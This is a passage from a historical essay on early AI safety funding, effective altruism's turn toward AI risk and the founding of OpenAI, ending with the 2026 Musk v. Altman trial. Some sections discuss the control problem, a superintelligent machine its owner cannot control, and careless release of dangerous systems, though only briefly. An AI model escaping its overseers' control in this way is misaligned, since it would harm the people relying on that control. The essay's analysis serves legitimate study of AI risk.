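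The review is unusually frank for a funder's account of its own grant, but it was not independent. Dewey, who supplied many of the judgements, had helped to run the competition, and FLI's staff read the text before publication. The review named almost no projects, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders cannot check its judgements. Dewey had not examined the projects in depth and said he had little confidence in his ratings.

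### Two university centres and larger grants

Except for Bostrom's, the FLI awards were too small to establish a permanent research group. Two larger donations soon paid for such groups at leading universities. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in many subjects, gave Cambridge £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Huw Price led the centre, which had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley and studied the near-term and long-term effects of AI.

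The second centre was Russell's. On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had given Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, sixteen times what Russell had received from FLI. Open Philanthropy hoped an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for other researchers to learn about it. A centre can train doctoral students who may start groups elsewhere, while a small grant mostly pays for the time of people who already have jobs.

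Earlier in 2016 Open Philanthropy had decided to make AI risk a major priority. A second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "The Philanthropic Opportunity", explained that the cause met all three of Open Philanthropy's tests: it was important, other donors neglected it, and money could achieve something. Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on AI than on any other cause that year, by which it meant staff time more than money.

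In 2016, besides funding the Berkeley centre, Open Philanthropy granted $500,000 to MIRI, $100,000 to FLI and $32,000 to AI Impacts. Its grants to the four total about $6.2 million, more than five times its contribution in 2015. Much of that increase came from a general rise in its grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* puts its grants for all causes at over $100 million in 2016, up from less than $20 million the year before. The Berkeley grant also covered five years, so spending on AI safety rose more slowly than the totals suggest. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a far larger commitment to OpenAI.

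Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show how its opinion changed. It kept the first grant small because it was not convinced that MIRI's mathematical approach was better than the alternatives and found the quality of the work hard to judge. It then gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*.

### Respectability and the influence of a few donors

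FLI wrote in its annual report that it had helped the subject to "go mainstream" in 2015. Some of the evidence for this is good. As president of AAAI, Dietterich welcomed the grants and urged other funding agencies to join in (Etopia News, 2015). In 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, used some of the money for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The research went through peer review at ordinary journals and conferences, where specialists with no stake in AI risk could judge it.

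But established researchers lent the grants at least as much respectability as they gained from them. Dietterich won one himself. At least seven of the 37 winners had been in Puerto Rico, among them Russell, Rossi and Selman, who had helped to organise the conference. The seven received nearly two-fifths of the money, mostly because of the large grant for Bostrom's centre. Open Philanthropy thought that the panel had judged proposals on quality and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. Even so, applicants already known to the organisers had a better idea of what the organisers wanted.

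The letter may also deserve some of the credit that FLI gave to the grants. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and the foundation later used language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought that an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might be connected with the interest in FLI's competition, but had no specific evidence. The *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) says that White House reports on AI had cited the letters, but does not say that they had cited the grants.

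The grants probably helped most those researchers who were already curious about AI safety, who could now tell a head of department that the subject had funding and peer review. They did not convert the discipline as a whole, because far more money was available for ordinary AI research and few academics would have changed direction for $60,000 a year.

Research on the dangers of advanced AI depended on a handful of donors. Tallinn had funded the Puerto Rico conference. Musk provided $6 million of the roughly $7.2 million available for the first round of grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna provided the rest through Open Philanthropy. AI as a whole had many more donors. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* counted some $583 million in gifts to the wider field from 2015 onwards.

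The donors also relied on the same few advisers. Open Philanthropy named Amodei and Steinhardt as its main advisers on AI. Amodei helped choose the winners, and Steinhardt, who had represented Open Philanthropy in Puerto Rico, was the named recipient of an $88,050 award for a summer programme. Dewey wrote part of the research agenda, administered the grants based on it, and later assessed them for Open Philanthropy. GiveWell disclosed many of the personal ties, including that Soares, the head of MIRI, shared a house with two of its analysts. These disclosures let readers allow for conflicts of interest, but they did not add advisers with different views.

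In 2015 this was hard to avoid. So few people had studied the subject that reviewers who understood it were bound to know the applicants, and without these donors most of the work would have had no funding. The dependence became more troubling as Open Philanthropy grew. Its 2017 grant to MIRI was worth $1.25 million a year, about as much as the institute had raised from all its donors in 2014. A research group that relies so heavily on one funder has a strong reason to care what that funder thinks of its ideas.

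Open Philanthropy supported MIRI despite its doubts, so it did not use this power simply to reward agreement. But much could still depend on its taste. In its review of the FLI grants, it said it would probably not have funded any of the six policy and strategy projects on its list. They went ahead because FLI's panel, spending mostly Musk's money, had judged them differently.

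## How online forums and effective altruism took up the subject

Grants could only pay people who already wanted to do the research, and in 2014 few universities offered a way into the subject. Many newcomers found it through a few websites, a long online reading group and local meetings. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement, where some had begun to argue that preventing an AI catastrophe might do more good than buying bed nets against malaria. In August 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attacked that argument after a weekend at Google's headquarters, and its supporters had to clarify what they believed.

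### Where readers met the subject

Readers of LessWrong discussed Bostrom's book in a reading group that Grace led on behalf of MIRI from 15 September 2014 to 30 March 2015. As she explained in *Superintelligence reading group* (2014), the group covered about half a chapter a week. Every Monday she posted a summary with notes, questions and ideas for further research, which participants discussed in the comments. People who had no time to read the book could take part by reading her summaries.

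Interest faded over time. The comment counts on LessWrong's *Reading Group* page fall from 233 for the first session to 27 for the twenty-ninth and last. The first five sessions, on the history of AI, forecasts and the possible routes to superintelligence, drew 734 of the 1,753 comments. Two later sessions on methods for controlling a superintelligence drew 48 and 28. The session on Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was an exception, with 98. These counts don't include people who read without commenting.

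The group was open to criticism of Bostrom. In the sixth week, Grace concluded that his argument for a fast takeoff did not hold, and she published this conclusion under MIRI's sponsorship.

Debate was livelier on Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. An August 2015 post about AI charities drew 427 comments, though some were about other topics, such as whether aspiring doctors should become hedge-fund managers instead.

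The Effective Altruism Forum, which opened in 2014, brought AI risk before people who had joined the movement for other reasons. According to *July Open Thread* (2015), it had just had its busiest month, with over 14,000 visits from a much smaller number of readers. On 11 June 2015, ten days after he took over at MIRI, Soares spent three hours there answering questions. Asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy and international coordination rather than the mathematics his own institute worked on. He wrote that knowing how to build an aligned AI would not be enough, because someone would also have to make sure that people built it, and an arms race would make that much harder.

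Two specialised websites also started in 2014. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was for technical discussion of problems like those in MIRI's agenda. AI Impacts, the forecasting group, began as a joint project of Christiano and Grace. Muehlhauser (2014) announced it in *MIRI's September newsletter*, alongside the reading group.

People who wanted to do research could meet the researchers at MIRI's workshops and, in the summer of 2015, at a fellowship programme MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality. One contributor to the July thread had neglected a planned wiki on effective altruism for more than a month while preparing for the fellowship.

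Readers also gave money. Muehlhauser reported that more than 100 donors had taken part in MIRI's 2014 summer drive, which raised over $400,000. The 2015 summer drive was the institute's most successful yet. MIRI (2016) says that it doubled its core research team that year, though the team was so small that this took only a few people. It attributed the rising interest to Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference, so the forums were not its only source.

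People also came to the subject through local effective altruism groups. For Bostrom's US book tour in September 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute listed a talk in Boston hosted by FLI and Harvard Effective Altruism, and stops at Google and MIRI. Issa Rice's experience, described on his personal page *Effective altruism*, was probably more typical than that of anyone who became a researcher. He went to a meetup in Seattle in July 2014, joined online discussions and started a wiki on how to compare causes. He also tried to start a group at the University of Washington, which had met once by August 2015.

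### Why some effective altruists moved from poverty to AI

Effective altruism began by comparing the cost of saving a life in different countries. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction to the movement, points out that governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while in the poorest countries it costs far less. Anyone who thinks strangers' lives matter equally wherever they live has a strong reason to send money abroad.

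The argument for working on AI risk extends the same reasoning to time. If where people live makes no difference to the value of their lives, it is hard to explain why when they are born should. By this reasoning, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Bostrom had made this case in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", which *Timeline of effective altruism* describes as influential in the movement.

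According to Boing Boing (2015), if humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold, about 3 quadrillion people will have lived in total. The roughly 108 billion born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036% of them.

This matters even if future people count for less than present ones. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey, an effective altruist, took up a point of Yudkowsky's and supposed that each of the next dozen generations is only 10% as important as the present one. If the generations are of equal size, the dozen together are 1.2 times as important as everyone now alive.

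The weak point is the assumption that we owe something to people who may never exist. Ending a life differs from failing to start one, and many people think only the first wrongs somebody. One of Alexander's commenters thought it was a mistake to ignore real suffering for the sake of "hypothetical as yet unborn billions". Carey's fallback argument was that a disaster that killed the 8 billion people alive would be terrible enough, and that hardly anyone was studying how to compare such disasters.

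Effective altruists judged causes by their scale, neglectedness and tractability, much as Open Philanthropy did when it chose to fund AI safety. AI risk did very well on the first two, because the stakes might include the whole future and so few people worked on alignment that one more would add a great deal. Tractability was the difficulty. The three factors are multiplied together, so a donor has no reason to fund even a huge, neglected problem if money can't reduce it. A problem may also be neglected precisely because nobody can see what to do about it, as Ng had said of AI.

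### What $1,000 might buy

Some invented figures show how much depends on the probabilities. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser in the movement, that $15,000 given to an effective health charity buys about 300 years of healthy life. At that rate, $1,000 buys 20 years.

For AI, suppose that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left, a loss of 320 billion years of life. The value of a donation is that loss multiplied by how much the donation lowers the chance of catastrophe. If $1 billion of research would lower the chance by one percentage point, and each dollar had the same effect, $1,000 would lower it by 1 in 100 million. The last column counts 3 quadrillion people who live 70 years each.

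| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected years saved, people now alive | Expected years saved, 3 quadrillion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 3,200 | 2.1 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion | 32 | 21 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | 3.2 | 2.1 million |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0000032 | 2.1 |
| 10⁻⁶⁵ | practically none | practically none |

If only living people count, the AI donation does better than the health charity's 20 years in the first two rows and worse in the third. The two donations break even when the AI donation reduces the risk by about 1 in 16 billion. Nobody can tell a reduction of 1 in 10 billion from one of 1 in 100 billion, so a donor who cares only about the living can't calculate which donation is better. If future people count too, the break-even reduction falls to about 1 in 10 quadrillion, and the AI donation does much better in all of the first three rows.

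The calculation leaves out the possibility that a donation does harm. If $1,000 has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe but a 1.1 in 100 million chance of causing one, perhaps by speeding up the technology, the expected loss for people now alive is 320 years of life. A small mistake about whether the donation raises or lowers the risk therefore matters more than a large mistake about the size of its effect.

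### The weekend at Google

The Centre for Effective Altruism held its Effective Altruism Global conference on Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015. An enthusiastic participant described it in the HuffPost article *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*. More than 800 people applied and over 400 attended, up from 60 at the first summit, held in a California house in 2013. The programme included global poverty, animal welfare, policy and career choice, and the head of Google's philanthropic arm gave a keynote on working with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in East Africa. Smaller conferences followed in Oxford and Melbourne that August.

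The centrepiece was a panel on AI with Musk, Russell, Bostrom and Soares. Musk called AI the biggest existential risk he could see "by a fairly significant margin". He also complained that AI researchers were racing to create superintelligence without wondering what would happen if they succeeded. That complaint was too sweeping, since Russell was on the panel and FLI had just awarded grants, mostly from Musk's money, to researchers who wanted to study the question. Russell said that AI research should by definition mean building systems that benefit people, just as medicine means healing patients.

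Matthews attended for Vox and wrote *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He admired the movement and thought its work on poverty and factory farming had already done good. But he described it as very white, very male and full of technology workers, and wrote that it increasingly wanted to fund computer science to prevent an apocalypse. Several people told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He suspected that computer science graduates had persuaded one another that their own field offered the best way to save the world.

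Jeff Kaufman, who had not been persuaded, gave a talk at the conference in favour of work on poverty. He had expected to be on a panel and learned only two hours beforehand that he had to write a talk. He published the text as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he wrote that he was unhappy with how he had dealt with existential risk.

### The wizard and the ten dollars

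Matthews's main objection was to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Participants had told him that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk outweighed any work on poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He imagined a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. In the passage, which *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints, paying has an expected value of 10³² lives, even if the donor is almost certain that the wizard is lying. By this reasoning, the donor should pay the wizard and anyone else who claims that enough lives are at stake, a problem known as Pascal's mugging.

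The figure of 10⁵² is Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live if humanity travelled between the stars and ran minds on computers. Matthews quoted his claim that, even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Multiplying the quoted figures gives a result ten billion times larger. An error this large would ruin any calculation about bed nets, but here the conclusion stays the same, which is a good reason to be wary of the method.

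Matthews also argued that the probabilities were made up. A $1,000 donation to MIRI would save an expected 10³⁵ lives if it lowered the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, but practically none if it lowered the risk by 10⁻⁶⁵. He did not believe anyone understood the risk well enough to say which figure was right.

Alexander replied that a person who makes up a number still has to check that it is believable. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. In the same scenario, a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders has ended in a tie, and the researcher has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the probability of all of this happening at 10⁻⁶⁵. He miscounted the zeros in Matthews's figure and thought the coincidence was ten times more likely than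 a successful donation, when by Matthews's figures the two are equally likely. The correction hardly helps Matthews, because nobody who thinks about it would give AI research such a low chance of success.

This rules out 10⁻⁶⁵ but does not show that 10⁻¹⁷ is about right. The deeper problem is that expected-value reasoning doesn't require a donor to know which number is correct. A donor who gives each an even chance averages them and expects to save 5 × 10³⁴ lives. The most extravagant possibility that nobody can rule out therefore determines the answer, and the wizard exploits the same weakness.

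MIRI denied that it reasoned this way. Its *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) says that its staff thought a catastrophe was highly probable if nobody acted, and that they would have prioritised other projects if they had thought it very unlikely. Yudkowsky, who had first described the mugging problem as a puzzle, had explicitly rejected multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts. Matthews was therefore wrong about MIRI, his example, but he had good grounds for his report of what people at the conference said. The HuffPost account endorses the same argument, saying that work on AI safety could do extraordinary good "even if the actual chance of catastrophe is low".

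Much of the confusion came from mixing up two probabilities. On the panel, Bostrom had described people's chance of making a difference to AI risk as "low", and some listeners thought he meant the chance of a catastrophe. He told MIRI afterwards that he had meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world, and compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential election campaign. Carey quoted an estimate by Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, that a volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging such an election. People don't generally call volunteering a Pascal's mugging, despite those odds.

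The comparison is a good reply to the idea that any argument from a small individual chance is a trick. But campaigners can estimate their chances from past election results, and they know which candidate they are helping, whereas there are no past superintelligences to learn from. The best evidence that the danger was not vanishingly unlikely came from Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the most-cited AI authors who replied gave human-level machines an 8% chance of leading to existential catastrophe. That is far too high for Pascal's mugging, though it hardly fits MIRI's term "high-probability" either. Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether research would help.

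Carey went too far in arguing that people unsure about Matthews's doubts should guess somewhere nearer 50%, because the case for a donation depends on several uncertain steps. If five independent steps each have an even chance, all five hold only about 3% of the time, though that is still far more than 10⁻¹⁷.

### Self-interest, poverty and unintended harm

Carey replied that critics who accused computer scientists of serving themselves would also dismiss anyone from outside the field as ignorant. He added that Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI, and that Bostrom had come to the subject from philosophy. This is a fair defence of a few leading figures, but it doesn't answer the suspicion that a hall full of programmers will overrate a problem that programmers might solve. That suspicion doesn't show that they were wrong about the problem, however.

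Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse, and they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor. They also said that a minority of members focused on AI. Funding figures support this. According to HuffPost, the movement directed $28 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014, about four times what FLI awarded for AI research the next year. Matthews was right, however, that the movement was shifting toward AI.

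A commenter on Hutchinson's reply explained that people who thought their own next donation would do more good elsewhere might still want some of the world's money to go to AI safety. Another added that it would be strange for an industry worth billions to have nobody thinking about what would happen if it succeeded. This is a better argument than the one about 10⁵² people because it doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, but it justifies only a modest effort and doesn't show that a donor should choose AI over bed nets.

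Matthews also worried that a movement devoted to recruiting members might become good at growing and not much else. That criticism has lasted, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of increasingly directing their money to one another.

His remaining objection was that the obvious way to tackle AI risk was to do more AI research, which might bring the disaster closer. Carey answered that people could also work on policy, strategy and forecasting, and could try to advance safety techniques faster than capabilities. He thought it would be odd if every one of these made things worse. But some members of the movement did not keep to the safer options and went on to build AI themselves.

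### Three careers

Grace was already central to this small community in 2014, when she ran the reading group and started AI Impacts. She attended the Puerto Rico conference the following January and then won one of FLI's smaller grants. Later surveys by AI Impacts became a standard source for the kind of forecasts that the reading group had discussed in its second week.

Some of Christiano's blog posts dealt with questions that interested MIRI, and his ideas about overseeing AI led to his work at OpenAI. After leaving the company, he founded the Alignment Research Center, in 2021 according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. He was already doing research as a doctoral student when he wrote the posts, but the forums gave him readers for work that had no obvious journal.

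Dario Amodei came to the subject through an earlier interest in charity. In 2010 he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, *My donation for 2009* (Amodei, 2010), on how he had chosen a charity to support. Five years later he helped choose FLI's grants. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with several others who had left OpenAI.

His career is also relevant to Matthews's last objection. An editorial in *The Economist*, reprinted in the *Hindustan Times* as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), says effective altruists helped start both OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. It concludes that they have probably made AI advance faster by adding laboratories and therefore competition.

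## The founding of OpenAI and the dispute over its purpose

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. They founded OpenAI within seven months.

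Many of the founders' emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order, and Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, summarises further exhibits from the trial in 2026. Each side picked messages that helped its case, so the record has gaps. The emails are still useful because the founders wrote them before the dispute began.

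### From an email to a laboratory

Altman's first message already contained most of the plan. He thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, who would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world.

On 24 June Altman added details, and Musk agreed to all of them. The laboratory would try to be the first to build general AI and would use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. Altman, Musk, Gates, Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar would decide how to use the technology when the right choice was not obvious. They would keep discussing which work to release as open source.

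Altman, who had called for regulation on his blog a few months earlier, was also planning a public letter asking governments to regulate AI laboratories. He proposed to delay it until the new laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support it then.

That summer Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation based on more than 80 interviews, traces OpenAI to this dinner. It places the dinner a few weeks after Musk's birthday party in July but gives no exact date. A longer version, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), adds that they met in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park and that Dario Amodei was there.

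On 14 August Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX, his rocket company. DeepMind's founders had demanded independent oversight as a condition of the sale to Google, but three of Google's leaders, Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt, attended the meeting. Suleyman warned them that the public would blame Google for lost jobs, and argued that the company would have to share its wealth. Schmidt called the worries overblown, and Page agreed. According to ABS News Service, the board never met again. This account relies on three unnamed people, but if it is right, the best-known attempt to govern general AI from inside a company failed after one meeting, and Musk had another reason to want a laboratory outside Google.

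By October the founders were discussing money and control. Altman proposed a "Safety Board", beginning with himself and Musk, that would have to consent, as a "second key", before anything dangerous was released. In November he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws. The public announcement in December mentioned neither the board nor the rule.

Musk's view of the legal structure changed within days. On 20 November he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI later published this message to show that he had questioned the non-profit from the start. In another email that month, he suggested a pure non-profit devoted to spreading strong AI widely, which he wanted to call "Freemind" in contrast to DeepMind. He apparently wrote this email after a call with Greg Brockman, who was assembling the team.

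The most important recruit was Sutskever, who had helped to start the deep-learning boom in 2012 and was working at Google. On the morning of 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". At 12:15, Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word. The announcement was due at 1:30. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. Many of them had evidently not joined for the money, since Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, according to an email from Brockman.

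The announcement described OpenAI as a non-profit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. It said that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, but did not promise that they would publish everything. Altman and Musk were the co-chairs.

### One billion dollars

The announcement put the donors' total commitments at $1 billion, the figure Musk had asked for. In November Brockman was working with a draft that mentioned $100 million, and Musk told him they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Musk added that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever nobody else provided.

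TechYes, which reproduces a later version of Field's list of exhibits, covers the plans and payments of the next two years. The table's totals come from OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024).

| Promise or payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Commitment announced in December 2015, all donors | $1 billion |
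| Plan of early 2016 for three years: Musk $20 million a year, Altman $10 million, others $5 million | $105 million |
| Musk's payments in 2016, by his financial adviser's count | $15.4 million |
| Musk's payments in 2017, as counted that August | $16 million |
| Musk's total, as reported at the trial | $38 million |
| Other donors' total, according to OpenAI | More than $90 million |

Donors gave the non-profit roughly $130 million, about an eighth of the announced sum, and Musk provided less than a third of that. He stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in August 2017, during an argument over who would control the organisation. Much of what he gave after that probably paid the rent on its building. In 2023 he publicly wrote that he had donated about $100 million, which neither side's figures support.

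The comparison is a little unfair to the donors, because the announcement said that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years. In 2016 OpenAI had 52 employees and a total income of around $13 million. The billion-dollar pledge was useful in December 2015, mainly as a signal to researchers and rivals, but OpenAI could not use it to pay for the computers it wanted most by 2017.

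### Why the founders thought they should build it

The founders argued that people would build advanced AI whatever anyone did, and that if one company built it first, that company would have far too much power. They concluded that a laboratory without shareholders should build it and share the results.

Altman gave no argument for the first step in his email, and his own plan raises a doubt about it. He believed that around 50 people mattered so much that hiring many of them could change who won. In a field that small, an agreement between a few employers might have slowed development, at least for a while. But the basic methods were already public, and companies in the United States, Britain and China were competing for people who could use them, so a pause among a few American companies might not have lasted.

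Google was the company the founders had in mind. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That was an exaggeration, since Facebook and Baidu also had strong laboratories, but it matches how he felt at the time. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news.

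For the third step, the founders relied on a balance of power. In March 2016, a fact checker for *Wired* asked whether OpenAI wanted the most sophisticated AI in as many hands as possible. Brockman did not claim to have all the answers, but he replied that many agents of about the same ability could keep any one bad actor in check.

This is a sensible answer to the fear that somebody will use AI to dominate everyone else. It does much less to address Bostrom's control problem, in which the danger comes from a machine that its owner cannot control, because giving such a machine to many owners instead of one doesn't make it easier to control. The balance also depends on the agents staying roughly equal, which requires a takeoff slow enough for the others to keep up with the leader.

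### The objections to openness

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on Slate Star Codex. He imagined two researchers, Dr. Good, who wants to test her AI thoroughly before switching it on, and Dr. Amoral, who does not care. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had been that the best researchers would work with Dr. Good and give her a big enough lead to be careful. But if she publishes her designs, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on while she is still testing.

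Suppose, for illustration, that each group able to build a dangerous system has a 1% chance of releasing it carelessly, and that the groups act independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n groups, which is 1% for one group, 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Openness is a very bad idea if a single careless release is fatal. But if the other 99 groups can contain the damage, most of the danger disappears, and the founders' worry about monopoly becomes the more serious one.

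Alexander conceded this. He thought openness would be right if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, and wrong if it improved suddenly and was hard to control. The founders had not said publicly why they expected the first case, although Altman had written about the risk of machines that improve themselves.

Bostrom examined the question in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", a paper he circulated in 2016. He expected openness to do good in the short and medium term, because it would spread useful technology faster. In the longer term, it could narrow the gap between competitors, so that any that paused to take precautions would lose the lead. But it might also prevent a small group from keeping the benefits to itself, so he did not reject it outright. He thought that publishing safety techniques and goals looked good on almost any assumption, but that publishing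 the source code of a very capable system did not.

The same objection reached Musk privately. On 2 January 2016 he received an email complaining about the interviews in which he and Altman had praised open source. The sender called their approach "actually very dangerous" and linked to Alexander's post. The name is redacted in the published archive, but TechYes identifies the sender as Hassabis. He ran the laboratory that OpenAI meant to compete with, so he also had a commercial reason to object.

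Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He restated Alexander's argument accurately and accepted its conclusion for the long run. As OpenAI came closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

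This exchange is the most revealing document from OpenAI's first months because it shows that, three weeks after the launch, the research director's private view of openness was quite different from the one most readers would have taken from the interviews. OpenAI partly disclosed this in March, when Brockman told *Wired*'s fact checker that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the longer term, but he did not mention the recruitment motive.

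Alexander had feared that openness would help the careless. Two years later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, raised a different objection. He told Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance for free and apply it on a much larger scale. He feared that openness would strengthen the company OpenAI was supposed to balance.

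### The fight over control

In December 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at another of his companies that a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving fast and OpenAI lacked urgency. In the summer of 2017 he, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed turning OpenAI into a business or adding a business to it. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three about 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly.

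Brockman and Sutskever would not accept it. In September they reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that they should either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed themselves.

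The founders had agreed in 2015 that no single company should control general AI, but this argument showed that they had never settled who would control their own. Altman's five governors and the Safety Board were early answers, but neither dealt with what would happen if the people in control stopped trusting one another.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure" compared with Google. He liked Karpathy's suggestion of attaching it to Tesla, but the others refused, and he left the board in February. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit that capped investors' returns, and received $1 billion from Microsoft, as much as its donors had announced in 2015.

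Both sides later gave simplified accounts of the dispute. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) said that Musk had abandoned the enterprise, declared it doomed and then tried to destroy it when it succeeded. The emails support the first two claims, since in December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%". Musk said that his co-founders had deceived him about the non-profit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* recounts that his lawyers quoted Brockman's private diary from November 2017 as evidence that the co-founders had secretly made other plans. But Musk had wanted a for-profit company too, provided that he controlled it.

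### What the trial of 2026 added

The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charitable purpose for which he had donated. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle and had "sour grapes", according to Fortune (2026). Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his donations, as Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He said he had relied on the founding mission and the corporate charter.

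In his most quoted testimony, Musk said he had asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk said Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

Other people confirm part of this. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes a long argument between the two men by a pool on a summer night, and it includes the accusation. The book was published in 2017, seven years before the lawsuit. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* repeats its account of Page's position, that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark was an ally of Musk, whose money had paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants, but he was not trying to win a lawsuit. Metz and colleagues also tell the story, and they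 interviewed two guests at the party. The quarrel almost certainly took place, and Page very probably used the word. However, none of these accounts comes from Page himself, and Musk is the only source for the remark that human extinction would be fine.

The claim that OpenAI exists because of the quarrel is much weaker. Metz and colleagues date the quarrel to Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015. By then Altman had already proposed the laboratory, and Musk had agreed to the plan in June. *The control key* (2023), a magazine article by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. That is early enough to have led to OpenAI, but it leaves two years before anything happened. Musk and Page may have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson reports that Musk raised the subject with Page almost obsessively.

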